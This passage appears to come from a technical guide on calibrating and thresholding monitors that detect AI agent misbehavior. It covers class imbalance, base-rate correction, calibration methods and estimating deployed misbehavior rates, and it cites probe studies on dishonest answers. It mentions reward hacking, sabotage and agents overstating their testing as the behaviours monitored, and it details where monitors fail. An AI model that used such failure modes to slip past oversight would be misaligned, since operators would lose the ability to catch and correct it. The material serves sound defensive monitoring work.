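Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, tested this with activation probes. They trained some probes to detect spam emails from the activations of Gemma-2-9b, and others to detect dishonest answers from those of Llama 3.3 70B. The balanced training sets had equal numbers of benign and bad examples. The unbalanced sets had 1,750 benign examples for spam or 340 for dishonesty, however few bad ones they had. They also tested the spam probes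 on text messages, which were not in the training data. Half the examples in every test set were bad.

The table shows how much the unbalanced condition improved on the balanced one, averaged over the five probes with the highest AUROC.

| Test | Measure | 1 to 10 bad examples | 50 to 150 bad examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam emails | AUROC | +0.045 | 0.000 |
| Spam emails | Detection rate at 1% false alarms | +9.3 points | +1.5 points |
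| Dishonest answers | AUROC | +0.055 | +0.007 |
| Dishonest answers | Detection rate at 1% false alarms | +3.4 points | +4.1 points |
| Spam text messages | AUROC | +0.012 | −0.011 |
| Spam text messages | Detection rate at 1% false alarms | −3.1 points | −5.9 points |

When the probes trained on ten or fewer bad examples, adding the extra benign ones raised AUROC by about 0.05 on data like their training data. With 50 or more bad examples, AUROC hardly changed. On text messages, the probes detected less spam after training with the extra emails, though Tyagi and Heimersheim call those results inconclusive. Moving a monitor from staged misbehavior to real sessions is a similar change, so the gain may not carry over. Spam is also an easy concept for a language model, and a probe for subtle sabotage may need more than a handful of examples.

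The linear probes in these experiments used class weights, even with 1,750 benign examples and only one bad one. The extra benign examples could therefore improve the estimate of what benign activations look like without outweighing the bad class. A developer can likewise weight the classes instead of discarding benign examples.

Tyagi and Heimersheim also asked GPT-4o-mini to write new spam emails modelled on one to ten real ones. Doubling the number of spam examples this way raised AUROC by 0.026 and the detection rate by 10.4 points for the five best probes, about as much as doubling the number of real examples. Performance got worse at ten or twenty times the original number, especially when there were very few real examples. The probes had probably begun to learn the style of the generated emails, and a human check found that some of those emails were nearly identical. It is also hard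 to judge whether synthetic examples are realistic when the misbehavior has been seen only a few times.

Medical researchers have tested balancing on much larger datasets and found little benefit. Van den Goorbergh and colleagues ran 24 simulated scenarios 2,000 times each and found no systematic improvement in AUROC from undersampling, oversampling or SMOTE. Undersampling often reduced it. With 2,500 patients and an event rate of 1%, undersampling leaves the model about 50 patients to learn from, half of them with the event. In *Tipping the Balance* (2026), Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues retrained published risk models on ten clinical datasets covering 605,842 patients. Oversampling changed AUROC by −0.002, undersampling by −0.004 and SMOTE by −0.01.

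Those models use at most a few dozen clinical measurements, whereas a probe may use thousands of activations, so the results may not transfer exactly. But they match the probe experiments, in which discarding benign examples didn't help a monitor tell the classes apart. Undersampling saves compute, which may be a good enough reason to do it when there are millions of sessions.

In a case study by van den Goorbergh and colleagues, about 20% of the ovarian tumors were malignant, and every method of balancing the training data made the estimated risks much too high. A doctor who used a balanced model to refer patients for surgery at an estimated risk of 30% or more would have done worse than by referring nobody, after accounting for the harm of unnecessary surgery. Developers can easily miss this error because AUROC doesn't reflect it. The review *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (2026) found that none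 of 71 empirical studies of SMOTE and related methods reported whether the probabilities were accurate.

### Correcting scores for the base rate

The correction uses the same odds formula as precision, but for one score instead of all alarms together. Suppose a session has score *s*, and scores like it are *L* times as common among bad sessions as among benign ones. If *t* is the base rate in training and *b* is the base rate in deployment, then:

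odds in training = *t* / (1 − *t*) × *L*

odds in deployment = *b* / (1 − *b*) × *L*

Under label shift, *L* is the same in both. If the score is an accurate probability for the training mix, the odds in training are *s* / (1 − *s*). Dividing the second equation by the first removes *L*, which nobody has to measure:

corrected odds = *s* / (1 − *s*) × [*b* / (1 − *b*)] / [*t* / (1 − *t*)]

To correct a score, the operator multiplies its odds by the deployed base-rate odds and divides by the training base-rate odds. Elkan (2001) proved an equivalent formula in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* and pointed out that it lets a classifier trained at one base rate give correct probabilities at another.

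A monitor trained on balanced data has training odds of 1 to 1. At a deployed base rate of 0.1%, the odds are 1 to 999, so the operator divides every score's odds by 999. For example, a score of 0.95 has odds of 19 to 1, and dividing by 999 gives 0.019, or a probability of about 1.9%.

| Score after balanced training | Odds in training | Probability at a 1% base rate | Probability at a 0.1% base rate |
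|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 to 1 | 1% | 0.1% |
| 0.95 | 19 to 1 | 16% | 1.9% |
| 0.99 | 99 to 1 | 50% | 9% |
| 0.999 | 999 to 1 | 91% | 50% |
| 0.9999 | 9,999 to 1 | 99% | 91% |

A dashboard that rounds to two decimal places shows scores of 0.999 and 0.9999 both as 1.00. At a base rate of 0.1%, however, a session with the first score is as likely to be benign as bad, while a session with the second is ten times as likely to be bad as benign. A monitor with balanced training should therefore report log odds (the natural logarithm of the odds) or give scores to at least five decimal places. The operator also needs an estimate of the deployed base rate, and if that estimate is twice the true rate, all the corrected odds will be twice what they should be.

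In logistic regression, the usual way to train a linear probe, the correction changes a single number. The model adds a constant, called the intercept, to a weighted sum of its inputs, and the total is the log odds. Multiplying the odds by a factor means adding the factor's logarithm to the total. King and Zeng therefore subtract from the intercept

ln[(1 − *b*) / *b* × *t* / (1 − *t*)]

and leave every other coefficient alone. To go from 50% to 0.1%, the operator subtracts ln 999, or about 6.9.

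The simulations by van den Goorbergh and colleagues provide a check on this formula. They measured the correction each model's log odds needed to make its predicted risks right on average. For a model trained on balanced data, the formula gives −4.6 at an event rate of 1%, −2.2 at 10% and −0.8 at 30%. The median corrections they measured were −4.5 or lower, −2.1 or lower and −0.7 or lower. Refitting only the intercept on the original, unbalanced data brought the median corrections to between −0.07 and 0.03.

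The correction doesn't change which of two sessions has the higher score, so AUROC stays the same. An operator who corrects the scores and moves the threshold from 0.95 to 0.019 gets the same alarms, but can now read the scores as probabilities. A session just above the threshold has about a 1.9% chance of being bad, and adding up the scores of a set of alarms gives the expected number of true alarms.

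When the developer used class weights, the training odds are the total weight of the bad examples divided by the total weight of the benign ones. It's easy to use the example counts by mistake. Suppose a developer trains a probe on 10 bad and 1,750 benign sessions, with weights that give each class the same total influence. The scores then behave as though *t* were 50%, so at a base rate of 0.1%, a score of 0.95 means a 1.9% chance that the session is bad. An operator who used the counts would take the training odds to be 1 to 175 and get 77%. If the developer undersampled, the correct ratio is the one left after discarding examples.

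King and Zeng also describe a way to build the correction into training. If the training data is balanced and the deployed base rate is 0.1%, each bad example gets a weight of 0.002 and each benign one a weight of 1.998. Unlike the usual class weights, which offset class imbalance, these restore the real base rate. When the model assumes the wrong relationship between inputs and risk, weighting can give better estimates than adjusting the intercept. But the developer has to retrain whenever the base rate changes, whereas adjusting the intercept takes one subtraction.

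The same method works for a monitor that distinguishes several kinds of misbehavior. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (Zhang, Batista and Kanhere, 2026) gives the general formula. The operator multiplies each class's probability by the ratio of its share in deployment to its share in training, then rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose a monitor trained on equal numbers of reward hacking, sabotage and benign sessions gives a session probabilities of 49%, 49% and 2%, respectively. If reward hacking occurs in 0.09% of real sessions and sabotage in 0.01%, the corrected probabilities are about 2.2%, 0.2% and 97.6%. Benign is now the most likely class, and reward hacking is nine times as likely as sabotage.

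### What a cut-off of 0.5 implies

Many classifiers raise an alarm at a score of 0.5 unless someone changes the setting. Elkan shows what any cut-off implies about costs. Let *F* be the cost of a false alarm and *M* the cost of a miss, and suppose that correct decisions cost nothing. If a session has probability *p* of being bad, flagging it has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *F*, and passing it has an expected cost of *p* × *M*. Flagging is at least as cheap when:

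*p* ≥ *F* / (*F* + *M*)

If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the operator should flag sessions with a 10% or higher probability of misbehavior. A cut-off of 50% makes sense if the two errors are equally bad.

After balanced training, though, a score of 0.5 corresponds to a probability of only 0.1% when the base rate is 0.1%. The rule gives that cut-off only if a miss is 999 times as bad as a false alarm. If a false alarm takes a reviewer half an hour, an operator who keeps the 0.5 cut-off is treating each miss as being as bad as losing about 500 hours, or three months of one person's work. That may be reasonable for sabotage of a production system, but it's hard to justify for an agent that overstates how thoroughly it tested some code.

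The implied weight of a miss relative to a false alarm also changes with the training ratio and the base rate. If the developer retrains the monitor with five benign examples for each bad one and the operator keeps the 0.5 cut-off, a miss counts as much as 200 false alarms instead of 999. The monitor then raises fewer alarms and misses more misbehavior, even though nobody has decided that misses matter less. If the balanced monitor and its cut-off stay the same but the base rate falls to 0.01%, a miss counts as much as 9,999 false alarms.

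Elkan warns that people often measure costs from inconsistent starting points. Reviewing a true alarm takes as long as reviewing a false one, so it isn't free. If the operator counts the cost of a review for every alarm, and the harm that an alarm would have prevented for every miss, the right cut-off is the cost of a review divided by that harm. A cut-off of 0.1% then means that the harm is worth 1,000 reviews, which is almost the same as before. The difference is larger at a cut-off of 50%, where the harm is worth two reviews instead of one.

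Rebalancing the training data is one way to make this choice. Elkan proves that a developer should multiply the number of benign examples by *p* / (1 − *p*) to make a learner with a 0.5 cut-off act as if the cut-off were *p*. For a cut-off of 0.1%, that means keeping one benign example in 999, which turns data with a base rate of 0.1% into a balanced set. But Elkan recommends training on the data as it is and applying the cost rule to the resulting probabilities, because changing the ratio has little effect on what standard Bayesian and decision-tree methods learn.

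Some developers want to weight the two classes equally. They often aim for balanced accuracy, the average of the detection rate and the share of benign sessions that the monitor passes. *On the Statistical Consistency of Algorithms for Binary Classification under Class Imbalance* proves that, under mild conditions and with enough data, either balanced training or a suitable threshold on ordinary probability estimates leads to the best possible value of this average. But with 999 benign sessions for each bad one, missing one bad session lowers balanced accuracy as much as 999 false alarms do. A developer who maximises balanced accuracy accepts that trade-off, as does an operator who keeps the 0.5 cut-off.

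### Calibrating the scores with labelled data

The base-rate correction works only if the scores are accurate probabilities for the training mix, and often they aren't. A model may be overconfident, so that only 80% of the sessions it scores at 0.95 are bad, even in a balanced test. Calibration methods correct the scores by comparing them with true labels on sessions held out of training.

Temperature scaling divides every score's log odds by one number, the temperature, chosen to fit the labelled sessions. A temperature of 2 turns a score of 0.95 into 0.81 and a score of 0.05 into 0.19, which is useful for an overconfident model. The method needs the least data because it fits only one number. But it leaves a score of 0.5 unchanged, so it can't correct for a change in the base rate. After balanced training, the operator also has to shift the log odds.

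Platt scaling fits both a shift and a stretch by running a logistic regression with the monitor's score as its only input. John Platt designed it for support vector machines, classifiers whose outputs can be any number. If the monitor's score is already a probability, it needs to be converted to log odds first. The right correction after undersampling adds a constant to the log odds, which a regression on the raw probability can't do. Phelps, Lizotte and Woolford (2024) prove in *Using Platt's scaling for calibration after undersampling* that Platt scaling on raw probabilities can't properly calibrate even a model that fits its undersampled data perfectly.

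Phelps and colleagues also prove an exception. Some models push their scores towards the middle in a particular S-shaped pattern, and the original version of Platt scaling works for these models even after undersampling. Because a developer rarely knows the shape of the errors in advance, Phelps and colleagues recommend fitting a smooth curve to the log odds instead of a straight line.

Isotonic regression assumes only that a higher score never means a lower probability. It sorts the labelled sessions by score, and wherever the share of bad sessions falls as the score rises, it merges the neighbouring groups and gives them their average. It repeats this until the share never falls. The result is a step function that can correct almost any pattern of errors, but each step needs enough good and bad sessions to give a reliable average.

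| Method | What it fits | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Base-rate correction | Nothing | Both base rates, and scores that are accurate for the training mix |
| Temperature scaling | One number | A small labelled sample, and a separate base-rate correction |
| Platt scaling | Two numbers | A labelled sample, with log odds as the input if the score is a probability |
| Isotonic regression | A staircase | A large labelled sample with many bad sessions |

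Whichever method the developer uses, the calibrated scores are right for the rate of misbehavior in the labelled sample. If half of that sample is misbehavior, the operator still has to apply the base-rate correction. If it is a random sample of deployed traffic, the calibration already includes the correction, and applying it again would make the scores far too low.

Liu (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Resampling*, compared these options on five public datasets, using two kinds of model that combine many decision trees. To calculate the expected calibration error, Liu sorted cases into bins by score, took the gap in each bin between the average score and the share of positive cases, and averaged the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of cases. The error averaged 0.052 without balancing, 0.061 with SMOTE and 0.186 with undersampling. Calibrating the SMOTE models reduced it to 0.021 with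 Platt scaling and 0.025 with isotonic regression.

The base-rate correction did not work on the SMOTE models. For the boosted trees, one of the two kinds, it raised the error from 0.090 to 0.096, while isotonic regression cut it to 0.026. Liu suggests that SMOTE's synthetic examples change what the positive class looks like, so the training data differs from real data in more than its base rate. The SMOTE models' scores were also only slightly inflated before the correction, so dividing by the full ratio probably lowered them too much. In van den Goorbergh and colleagues' simulations with logistic regression, however, SMOTE inflated the risks by about the full amount, and refitting the intercept corrected the average risk.

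A developer can't tell in advance which of these will happen, and examples written by a language model may cause the same problems as SMOTE's. After adding synthetic examples, calibrating on real ones is safer, but it may not be enough. *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* cites simulations in which calibration could not always repair the damage from balancing.

### Calibration with few bad sessions

Calibration requires bad sessions, which are scarce. If reviewers label 10,000 random sessions from the example service, they will find about ten bad ones. With ten, the 95% confidence interval for the overall level of risk runs from about half the estimate to nearly double. To know the level to within 10%, they would have to label about 400,000 sessions to find around 400 bad ones. Isotonic regression does even worse with so few bad sessions. If the three highest-scoring sessions in the sample all happen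 to be bad, it will give any later session that scores as high a 100% probability of being bad.

King and Zeng show that logistic regression also gives estimates that are too low when there are few bad examples. In a simple case, the intercept is too low by about half divided by the number of bad examples. With five bad examples among thousands of benign ones, the intercept is too low by 0.1, which makes the estimated odds about 10% too low. Correcting this bias is worthwhile, but it doesn't replace finding more examples, because the random error with five examples is several times as large.

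Calibrating on a balanced test set gives the developer many more bad sessions to work with, but it can leave too few benign ones to check the high scores. At a base rate of 0.1%, a session needs a balanced score of 0.999 before it is as likely to be bad as benign. To check that score, the developer has to confirm that only about one in a thousand test sessions that receive it is benign. Suppose 1,000 bad sessions and one benign session score around 0.999 in a test with equal numbers of each class. The 95% interval for the expected number of benign sessions runs from 0.03 to 5.6, so at the deployed base rate the true probability that such a session is bad could be anywhere from 15% to 98%. Testing more benign sessions, which are easy to collect, would narrow that range.

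The expected calibration error is a poor guide when bad sessions are rare, because nearly all the weight goes to sessions with low scores. Suppose the example monitor scores each of its 1,089 alarms at 0.95 and gives every other session the correct probability of about 0.01%. Only 8.3% of the alarms are true, so their scores are more than eleven times too high. But alarms are just 1.1% of sessions, so the error is only about 0.009, well below the average of 0.052 for Liu's unbalanced models. A monitor that gave every session the base rate of 0.1% would have an error of zero, but its scores couldn't separate bad sessions from good ones.

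A very large error after undersampling can be a sign of too little training data. Liu found that undersampling raised the error from 0.008 to 0.395 on the dataset with the rarest positives, where they made up 1.4% of cases. Only about 50 training examples were left, and the models gave high scores even to ordinary cases. A control model trained on a balanced random sample of the same size had almost the same error, so most of the increase came from having so little data.

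The Brier score, the average squared difference between the score and the truth (1 for bad, 0 for benign), has a similar weakness. A monitor that scores every session at 0.1% gets a Brier score of 0.001, close to the ideal of 0. An operator learns more by checking only the alarms. If the corrected probabilities of a day's alarms add up to 90 and reviewers confirm 88, the scores are about right for the sessions that matter most. If reviewers confirm only 20, the scores are too high, even if the average error over all traffic is low.

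### Prompted monitors

A prompted monitor has no training ratio for misbehavior. Its general training and the wording of the prompt still bias it toward answering yes or no, but nobody knows what base rate that bias corresponds to, so the operator has no value to use for *t* in the correction.

*What Does a Safety Label Measure?* (Barrios and Barrios, 2026) studied this tendency in fourteen open models that can read images. Each model was asked whether a scene was safe or unsafe for what the user wanted to do, and the researchers recorded the log odds of the word "unsafe" against "safe". The model directly answers "unsafe" when the log odds are above zero, which is equivalent to a probability cut-off of 0.5. In one pair of cases, a user asks for camera settings to photograph trains, first from above a rail yard and then while standing on the track. Qwen3.5-2B gave "unsafe" a probability of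 8.5% for the first scene and 26.9% for the second, so it ranked them correctly but called both safe.

On 600 pairs of one safe and one unsafe scene, Qwen3.5-2B gave the unsafe scene a higher score 88% of the time but labelled both scenes correctly only 40% of the time. Part of that gap is unavoidable, because choosing the riskier of two scenes is easier than judging each one alone. A better cut-off would have raised its accuracy on single scenes from 69.8% to 79.0%. The possible gain ranged from 1.5 to 10.3 percentage points across different wordings of the prompt, so a cut-off chosen for one wording may be wrong for another.

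For a prompted monitor, the operator has to use data to establish which base rate the scores reflect. If the model exposes its log odds, Platt scaling on a labelled sample will calibrate them to that sample's known base rate, and the operator can then correct them for the base rate in deployment. If the model only answers yes or no, there is no score to correct, and the operator has to rely on the detection and false-alarm rates. Adding "misbehavior is rare" to the prompt may reduce the number of alarms, but the operator would have to measure by how much.

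### Thresholds set at the batch average

Labelled data is expensive, so some methods set the threshold from unlabelled scores. One method flags every case that scores above the average for its batch. Barrios and Barrios found that this worked well on benchmarks that were about half unsafe. It raised accuracy from 69.8% to 76.9% for Qwen3.5-2B and from 72.8% to 79.0% for another small model, LFM2.5-VL-3B, almost the best that any single threshold could do.

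The method fails when the base rate changes. On three benchmarks, a combination of the two models flagged only 49% to 53% of scenes in batches where every scene was unsafe. When every case belongs to one class, the scores scatter around that class's average, and about half fall above it.

The monitor would also flag about half the sessions in a batch that is nearly all benign, if benign scores are spread evenly around their average. In the running example, it would flag about 50,000 of the 99,900 benign sessions each day, and even if it caught all 100 bad ones, only 0.2% of its alarms would be true. If the agents stopped misbehaving, it would still raise about 50,000 alarms a day. With lopsided scores, the share flagged could be well under half, but it would still depend on the shape of the benign scores and hardly at all on the number of bad sessions. An operator who rescales each day's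 scores to have the same average before applying a threshold will have the same problem.

A threshold that stays fixed across batches avoids this flaw. With a threshold from a frozen reference set, LFM2.5-VL-3B had a balanced accuracy of 79.1% on one benchmark whether 50% or 10% of the scenes were unsafe, and it flagged 81% of the scenes in all-unsafe batches. On another benchmark it flagged only 45% of the scenes in all-unsafe batches, because a fixed threshold can still be in the wrong place. Barrios and Barrios also set a threshold from labelled cases, aiming to miss 10% of unsafe scenes. This threshold kept misses near 10% at every base rate they tried, but it flagged between 35% and 80% of the safe scenes, depending on the benchmark.

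## Estimating the deployed base rate from the monitor's output

Both the precision formula and the score correction need the deployed base rate, which the operator rarely knows. The share of sessions that the monitor flags is a poor substitute because it includes false alarms. But an operator who knows the monitor's detection rate and false-alarm rate can use several methods to estimate the base rate from this share, without labelling any deployed sessions. These methods work well when misbehavior is common but badly when it is as rare as in the example.

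### Correcting the share flagged

Let *a* be the share of all sessions that the monitor flags. It consists of true alarms and false ones:

*a* = *bd* + (1 − *b*)*f*

Solving for the base rate gives:

*b* = (*a* − *f*) / (*d* − *f*)

The numerator removes the flags the monitor would raise even if every session were benign, and the denominator scales up the remainder to allow for misses. In the running example, the monitor flags 1.089% of sessions, so the estimate is (1.089% − 1%) / (90% − 1%) = 0.1%.

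Epidemiologists call this the Rogan-Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper on estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. Researchers in quantification, the field that estimates how large each class is, call it adjusted count. The detection and false-alarm rates can come from a balanced test, as long as they are the same in deployment. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, checked this in a simulation. They kept the true share of positive cases at 50% in the data they wanted to measure and varied it from 25% to 75% in the labelled data. The Rogan-Gladen estimate stayed unbiased, while four alternatives did not.

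When positive cases are common, the correction may hardly matter. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) measures how many skills (add-on packages for AI agents) have security vulnerabilities. Its classifier flagged 26.1% of them. On 200 skills with known labels, it caught 82.5% of the vulnerable ones and wrongly flagged 5.8% of the others. The corrected estimate is 26.5%, close to the original figure because the false alarms and misses almost cancelled out. An error of 0.1 percentage points in the false-alarm rate would have moved that estimate by only about 0.1 points.

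The formula fails if the detection rate equals the false-alarm rate. As Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, the share flagged is then the same at every base rate, so it carries no information about the true one. Statisticians say the base rate is not identifiable.

A monitor that never raises an alarm is one such case. Its detection rate and false-alarm rate are both zero, so the estimate is zero divided by zero, and the lack of alarms gives no information about how many defects there are. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied an agent that takes food and drink orders. An automatic gate passed all 100 test conversations in one batch, but human reviewers confirmed 23 distinct defects in them. The gate failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no response or broke a fixed rule. A language-model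 judge was also scoring the conversations, and it noted a suspected bug in 125 of a later set of 220, but nobody had connected its scores to the gate.

### Several kinds of misbehavior

Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018) extended the same idea to any number of classes in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*. Their method, black-box shift estimation, needs only the classifier's predicted labels, so it works even if the classifier is biased or badly calibrated. They acknowledge that epidemiologists used an earlier version in 1966.

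The method starts with a confusion matrix, a table of how often the classifier gives each verdict to each true class. With two classes, the matrix gives two equations for the running example:

0.01089 = 0.90 × *b* + 0.01 × (1 − *b*)

0.98911 = 0.10 × *b* + 0.99 × (1 − *b*)

The left-hand sides are the shares of deployed sessions that the monitor flags and passes. With more classes there are more equations, and inverting the matrix **C** solves them all at once. The estimated class shares are **C**⁻¹**v**, where **v** lists the share of deployed sessions that get each verdict.

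Lipton and colleagues assume that label shift is the only change between testing and deployment, that every class seen in deployment also appears in the labelled data, and that the matrix has an inverse. The second assumption fails if the deployed model misbehaves in a way that nobody has staged. The third fails if the monitor gives two classes the same mix of verdicts. If it does this for reward hacking and sabotage, for example, its output can be used to estimate their combined rate but not the rate of each. Lipton and colleagues suggest merging such classes.

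If the matrix is close to having no inverse, small sampling errors cause large errors in the estimate. To limit this, *Regularized Learning for Domain Adaptation under Label Shifts* (Azizzadenesheli, Yang and colleagues, 2019) added regularisation, a penalty for estimates far from the class shares in the labelled data. On two sets of small images, this method classified more accurately than earlier ones, especially with small samples and large shifts.

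The penalty could distort the estimate in misbehavior monitoring, because it pulls the estimate towards 50% if half the labelled data is misbehavior. If the true base rate is 0.1%, moving just 1% of the way to 50% gives an estimate of 0.6%, six times the true rate. A developer who uses this method should keep the penalty very small or change it to pull towards a realistic base rate.

### Using the scores as well as the alarms

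A monitor that outputs a score provides more information than one that only flags or passes. Marco Saerens, Patrice Latinne and Christine Decaestecker published a way to use it in 2002. Their procedure is a form of expectation-maximisation, which alternates between guessing the labels and re-estimating the quantity of interest. With two classes, it works like this:

1. Set the estimate *b* to the training base rate *t*.
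2. Correct each deployed session's original score for a base rate of *b*, using the odds formula given earlier.
3. Set *b* to the average of the corrected scores.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until *b* stops changing.

The result is the maximum-likelihood estimate, the base rate that makes the observed scores most probable. Suppose the example monitor gives only two scores, one to sessions it flags and one to sessions it passes. On a balanced test, 98.9% of flagged sessions and 9.2% of passed sessions are bad, so these percentages are the right scores for a training base rate of 50%. On the example's traffic, the estimate falls from 50% to 10% after one round, 0.9% after three and 0.21% after ten. It eventually reaches 0.1%, the same answer as the Rogan-Gladen formula, but an operator who stopped after ten rounds would report about twice the true rate.

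Like the score correction, this procedure needs scores that are accurate for the training mix. Alexandari, Kundaje and Shrikumar (2019) therefore calibrated the scores first in *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation*. Their bias-corrected version of temperature scaling adds a constant for each class, which for two classes makes it equivalent to Platt scaling on log odds. With this calibration, expectation-maximisation beat both confusion-matrix methods across a range of datasets and shifts. Alexandari et al. also proved that the likelihood is concave, so the procedure cannot get stuck at a false peak.

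Garg, Wu and colleagues (2020) show in *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation* that the confusion-matrix and maximum-likelihood methods are closely related. Both estimate the mix of classes that best reproduces the monitor's output in deployment. A confusion matrix calibrates the monitor only coarsely, because it sorts sessions into a few groups by verdict. When Garg and colleagues gave the maximum-likelihood method only this information, it did about as well as black-box shift estimation. The maximum-likelihood method's advantage comes from the finer detail in the scores. A session that barely reaches the threshold and one that scores 0.9999 both count as one flag in a confusion matrix, but the second is much better evidence of misbehavior.

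In their experiments, maximum likelihood had between a half and a tenth of the mean squared error of the alternatives, depending on the size of the shift. It was also more accurate than the alternatives in a simulation where one of two classes made up only 1% of the deployed data, but that simulation used the true probabilities as scores, so it had no calibration error. Garg and colleagues divide the method's error into one part from the limited number of deployed cases and another from miscalibration. Collecting more deployed cases reduces only the first part. In a simple example of theirs, the error from miscalibration is also proportional to how far the class shares have moved from 50%. Going from a balanced test to a base rate of 0.1% is almost the largest move possible.

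### Newer estimators

Zhang and colleagues propose updating the estimate one case at a time. Their method first accepts the classifier's most confident labels and counts how many fall in each class. It then goes through the remaining cases from most to least confident. For each one, it corrects the scores using the current class shares, assigns the most likely label, and adds that label to the count. A last pass corrects every case using the final shares.

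The table gives results for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, under the most extreme shift in the main comparison. Each figure is the mean squared error, multiplied by 1,000, in estimating the ratio of a class's share of the test data to its share of the labelled data. The methods used 2,500 labelled images for calibration.

| Method | No calibration | Bias-corrected calibration |
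|---|---|---|
| Regularised confusion matrix | 5.27 | 4.66 |
| Expectation-maximisation | 14.06 | 3.16 |
| Incremental update | 12.62 | 2.07 |

Expectation-maximisation did much worse than the confusion matrix when the scores weren't calibrated. The incremental method did best with calibration, but it counts only the most likely label for each case. In the running example, an alarm has an 8% chance of being true. If the monitor gave all its alarms the same score, the most likely label for each would be "benign" once the scores were corrected for the real base rate, and the method would count no misbehavior.

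*Graph–Smoothed Bayesian Black-Box Shift Estimator and Its Information Geometry* (Kimura, 2025) turns black-box shift estimation into a Bayesian model. The model treats both the confusion matrix and the class shares as uncertain, and gives a range of plausible values for each share. It also links similar classes, such as cars and buses, so that the estimate for a class with little data can draw on data from similar classes. Kimura tested it with 5,000 labelled images and 10,000 unlabelled ones. On CIFAR-10, the errors in the ten class shares added up to 0.025, compared with 0.052 for the best of four older methods. On CIFAR-100, the errors in the hundred shares added up to 0.22, compared with 0.71.

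Even that improvement may be too small for rare misbehavior. An error of 0.22 over a hundred classes averages 0.22 percentage points per class, and the rarest class in the test was only about 0.15% of the images. The links between classes also pull their estimated shares closer together. That could help with several related kinds of misbehavior, but with only two classes, bad and benign, it would pull the estimated base rate towards 50%. For a monitor, the range of plausible values is more useful than the improved estimate.

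### Small errors at a rare base rate

The Rogan-Gladen estimate is very sensitive to the false-alarm rate when misbehavior is rare. In every row of this table, the true base rate is 0.1%, and the operator believes the monitor detects 90% of bad sessions and flags 1% of benign ones.

| True error rates | Share flagged | Estimated base rate |
|---|---|---|
| As the operator believes | 1.089% | 0.100% |
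| False-alarm rate is 1.1% | 1.189% | 0.212% |
| False-alarm rate is 0.9% | 0.989% | −0.012% |
| Detection rate is 80% | 1.079% | 0.089% |
| Detection rate is 45% | 1.044% | 0.049% |

An error of a tenth of a percentage point in the false-alarm rate either doubles the estimated base rate or makes it negative. Even if the true detection rate were half what the operator believes, the estimate would be off by only 0.05 percentage points. The false-alarm rate matters more because it applies to 99,900 sessions a day and the detection rate to only 100.

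To know a false-alarm rate of 1% to within 0.1 points, with 95% confidence, the operator needs about 38,000 labelled benign sessions. The number of alarms also varies by chance from day to day. Edwards and colleagues give Rogan and Gladen's formula for the variance, which combines all the sources of uncertainty:

variance = [*a*(1 − *a*) / *n* + *b*²*d*(1 − *d*) / *m*₁ + (1 − *b*)²*f*(1 − *f*) / *m*₀] / (*d* − *f*)²

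Here *n* is the number of deployed sessions, *m*₁ the number of labelled bad sessions and *m*₀ the number of labelled benign ones. With one day's traffic and 38,000 labelled benign sessions, the estimate is 0.10% plus or minus 0.13 percentage points. That interval includes zero, so the operator can't tell whether there is any misbehavior. With the 1,000 benign sessions of an ordinary test set, the margin is 0.7 points, seven times the base rate.

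The formula also shows how to divide the labels between benign and bad sessions. In the example, the margin is smallest with about 330 benign sessions for each bad one. Lee and colleagues offer a simpler rule that gives about 29 benign sessions for each bad one, but it assumes the share flagged is close to the base rate, and here the share flagged is eleven times higher. Lipton and colleagues recommend equal numbers of each class. That makes sense when the operator has no idea what the deployed mix will be, but an operator who expects misbehavior to be rare should use nearly all the labels on benign sessions.

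Somebody has to check that those sessions are benign. Unreviewed traffic is good enough for training, but using it here would produce an estimated base rate of zero. The monitor flags 1.089% of unreviewed traffic, so the operator would take that as the false-alarm rate and subtract it from the share flagged, which is also 1.089%.

Edwards and colleagues work through a medical example of the same problem. In a study in East Africa, 12 of 225 pregnant women (5.3%) tested positive on a rapid HIV test. A separate validation study put the test's detection rate at 94.1% and its false-alarm rate at 3.1%, which gives a corrected HIV prevalence estimate of 2.4%. But the false-alarm rate came from only 32 people without HIV, one of whom tested positive. The standard error of the corrected estimate is 3.7 percentage points, larger than the estimate.

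### A good monitor can give a bad estimate

Researchers often use Youden's J, the monitor's detection rate minus its false-positive rate (*d* − *f*), to judge whether the correction will be stable. J is 1 for a perfect monitor and 0 for one that guesses. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) recommends reporting J before trusting any corrected estimate, because the correction divides any error in the measured rates by J, so a J of 0.1 makes the error ten times larger.

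Fiedler also tested measuring a judge's error rates on one model's answers and reusing them for another's. On biology questions, one judge had a J of 0.38 for the answers of Qwen 2.5 and only 0.09 for those of Gemma 3. Reusing the rates could make the less accurate model appear more accurate, with an interval that excluded the right answer. An operator takes the same risk when applying a monitor's error rates, measured on one agent, to that agent's successor.

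The example monitor's estimate is useless despite its excellent J of 0.89. When the base rate is low, the ratio of false alarms to true ones matters more than J. An operator may therefore get a better estimate from a stricter threshold than the one used for alarms. Suppose that at a higher threshold the monitor catches only 50% of bad sessions but flags just 0.01% of benign ones. J falls to 0.50, but with the same day's traffic and the same 38,000 benign sessions, the margin of error shrinks from 0.13 points to about 0.04, and the interval no longer includes zero. The operator still needs a reliable detection rate at the new threshold, because if the true rate is 25% instead of 50%, the estimate will be about half the true base rate.

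### Recognising a useless estimate

A negative estimate is the clearest warning. It means the monitor flagged fewer sessions than its assumed false-alarm rate would produce with no misbehavior, either by chance or because the assumed rate is wrong. Izbicki, Diniz and Bastos (2020), in *Sensitivity and specificity in prevalence studies*, point out that the Rogan-Gladen estimator often gives negative values, and that its users often treat the test's error rates as known when they are estimates.

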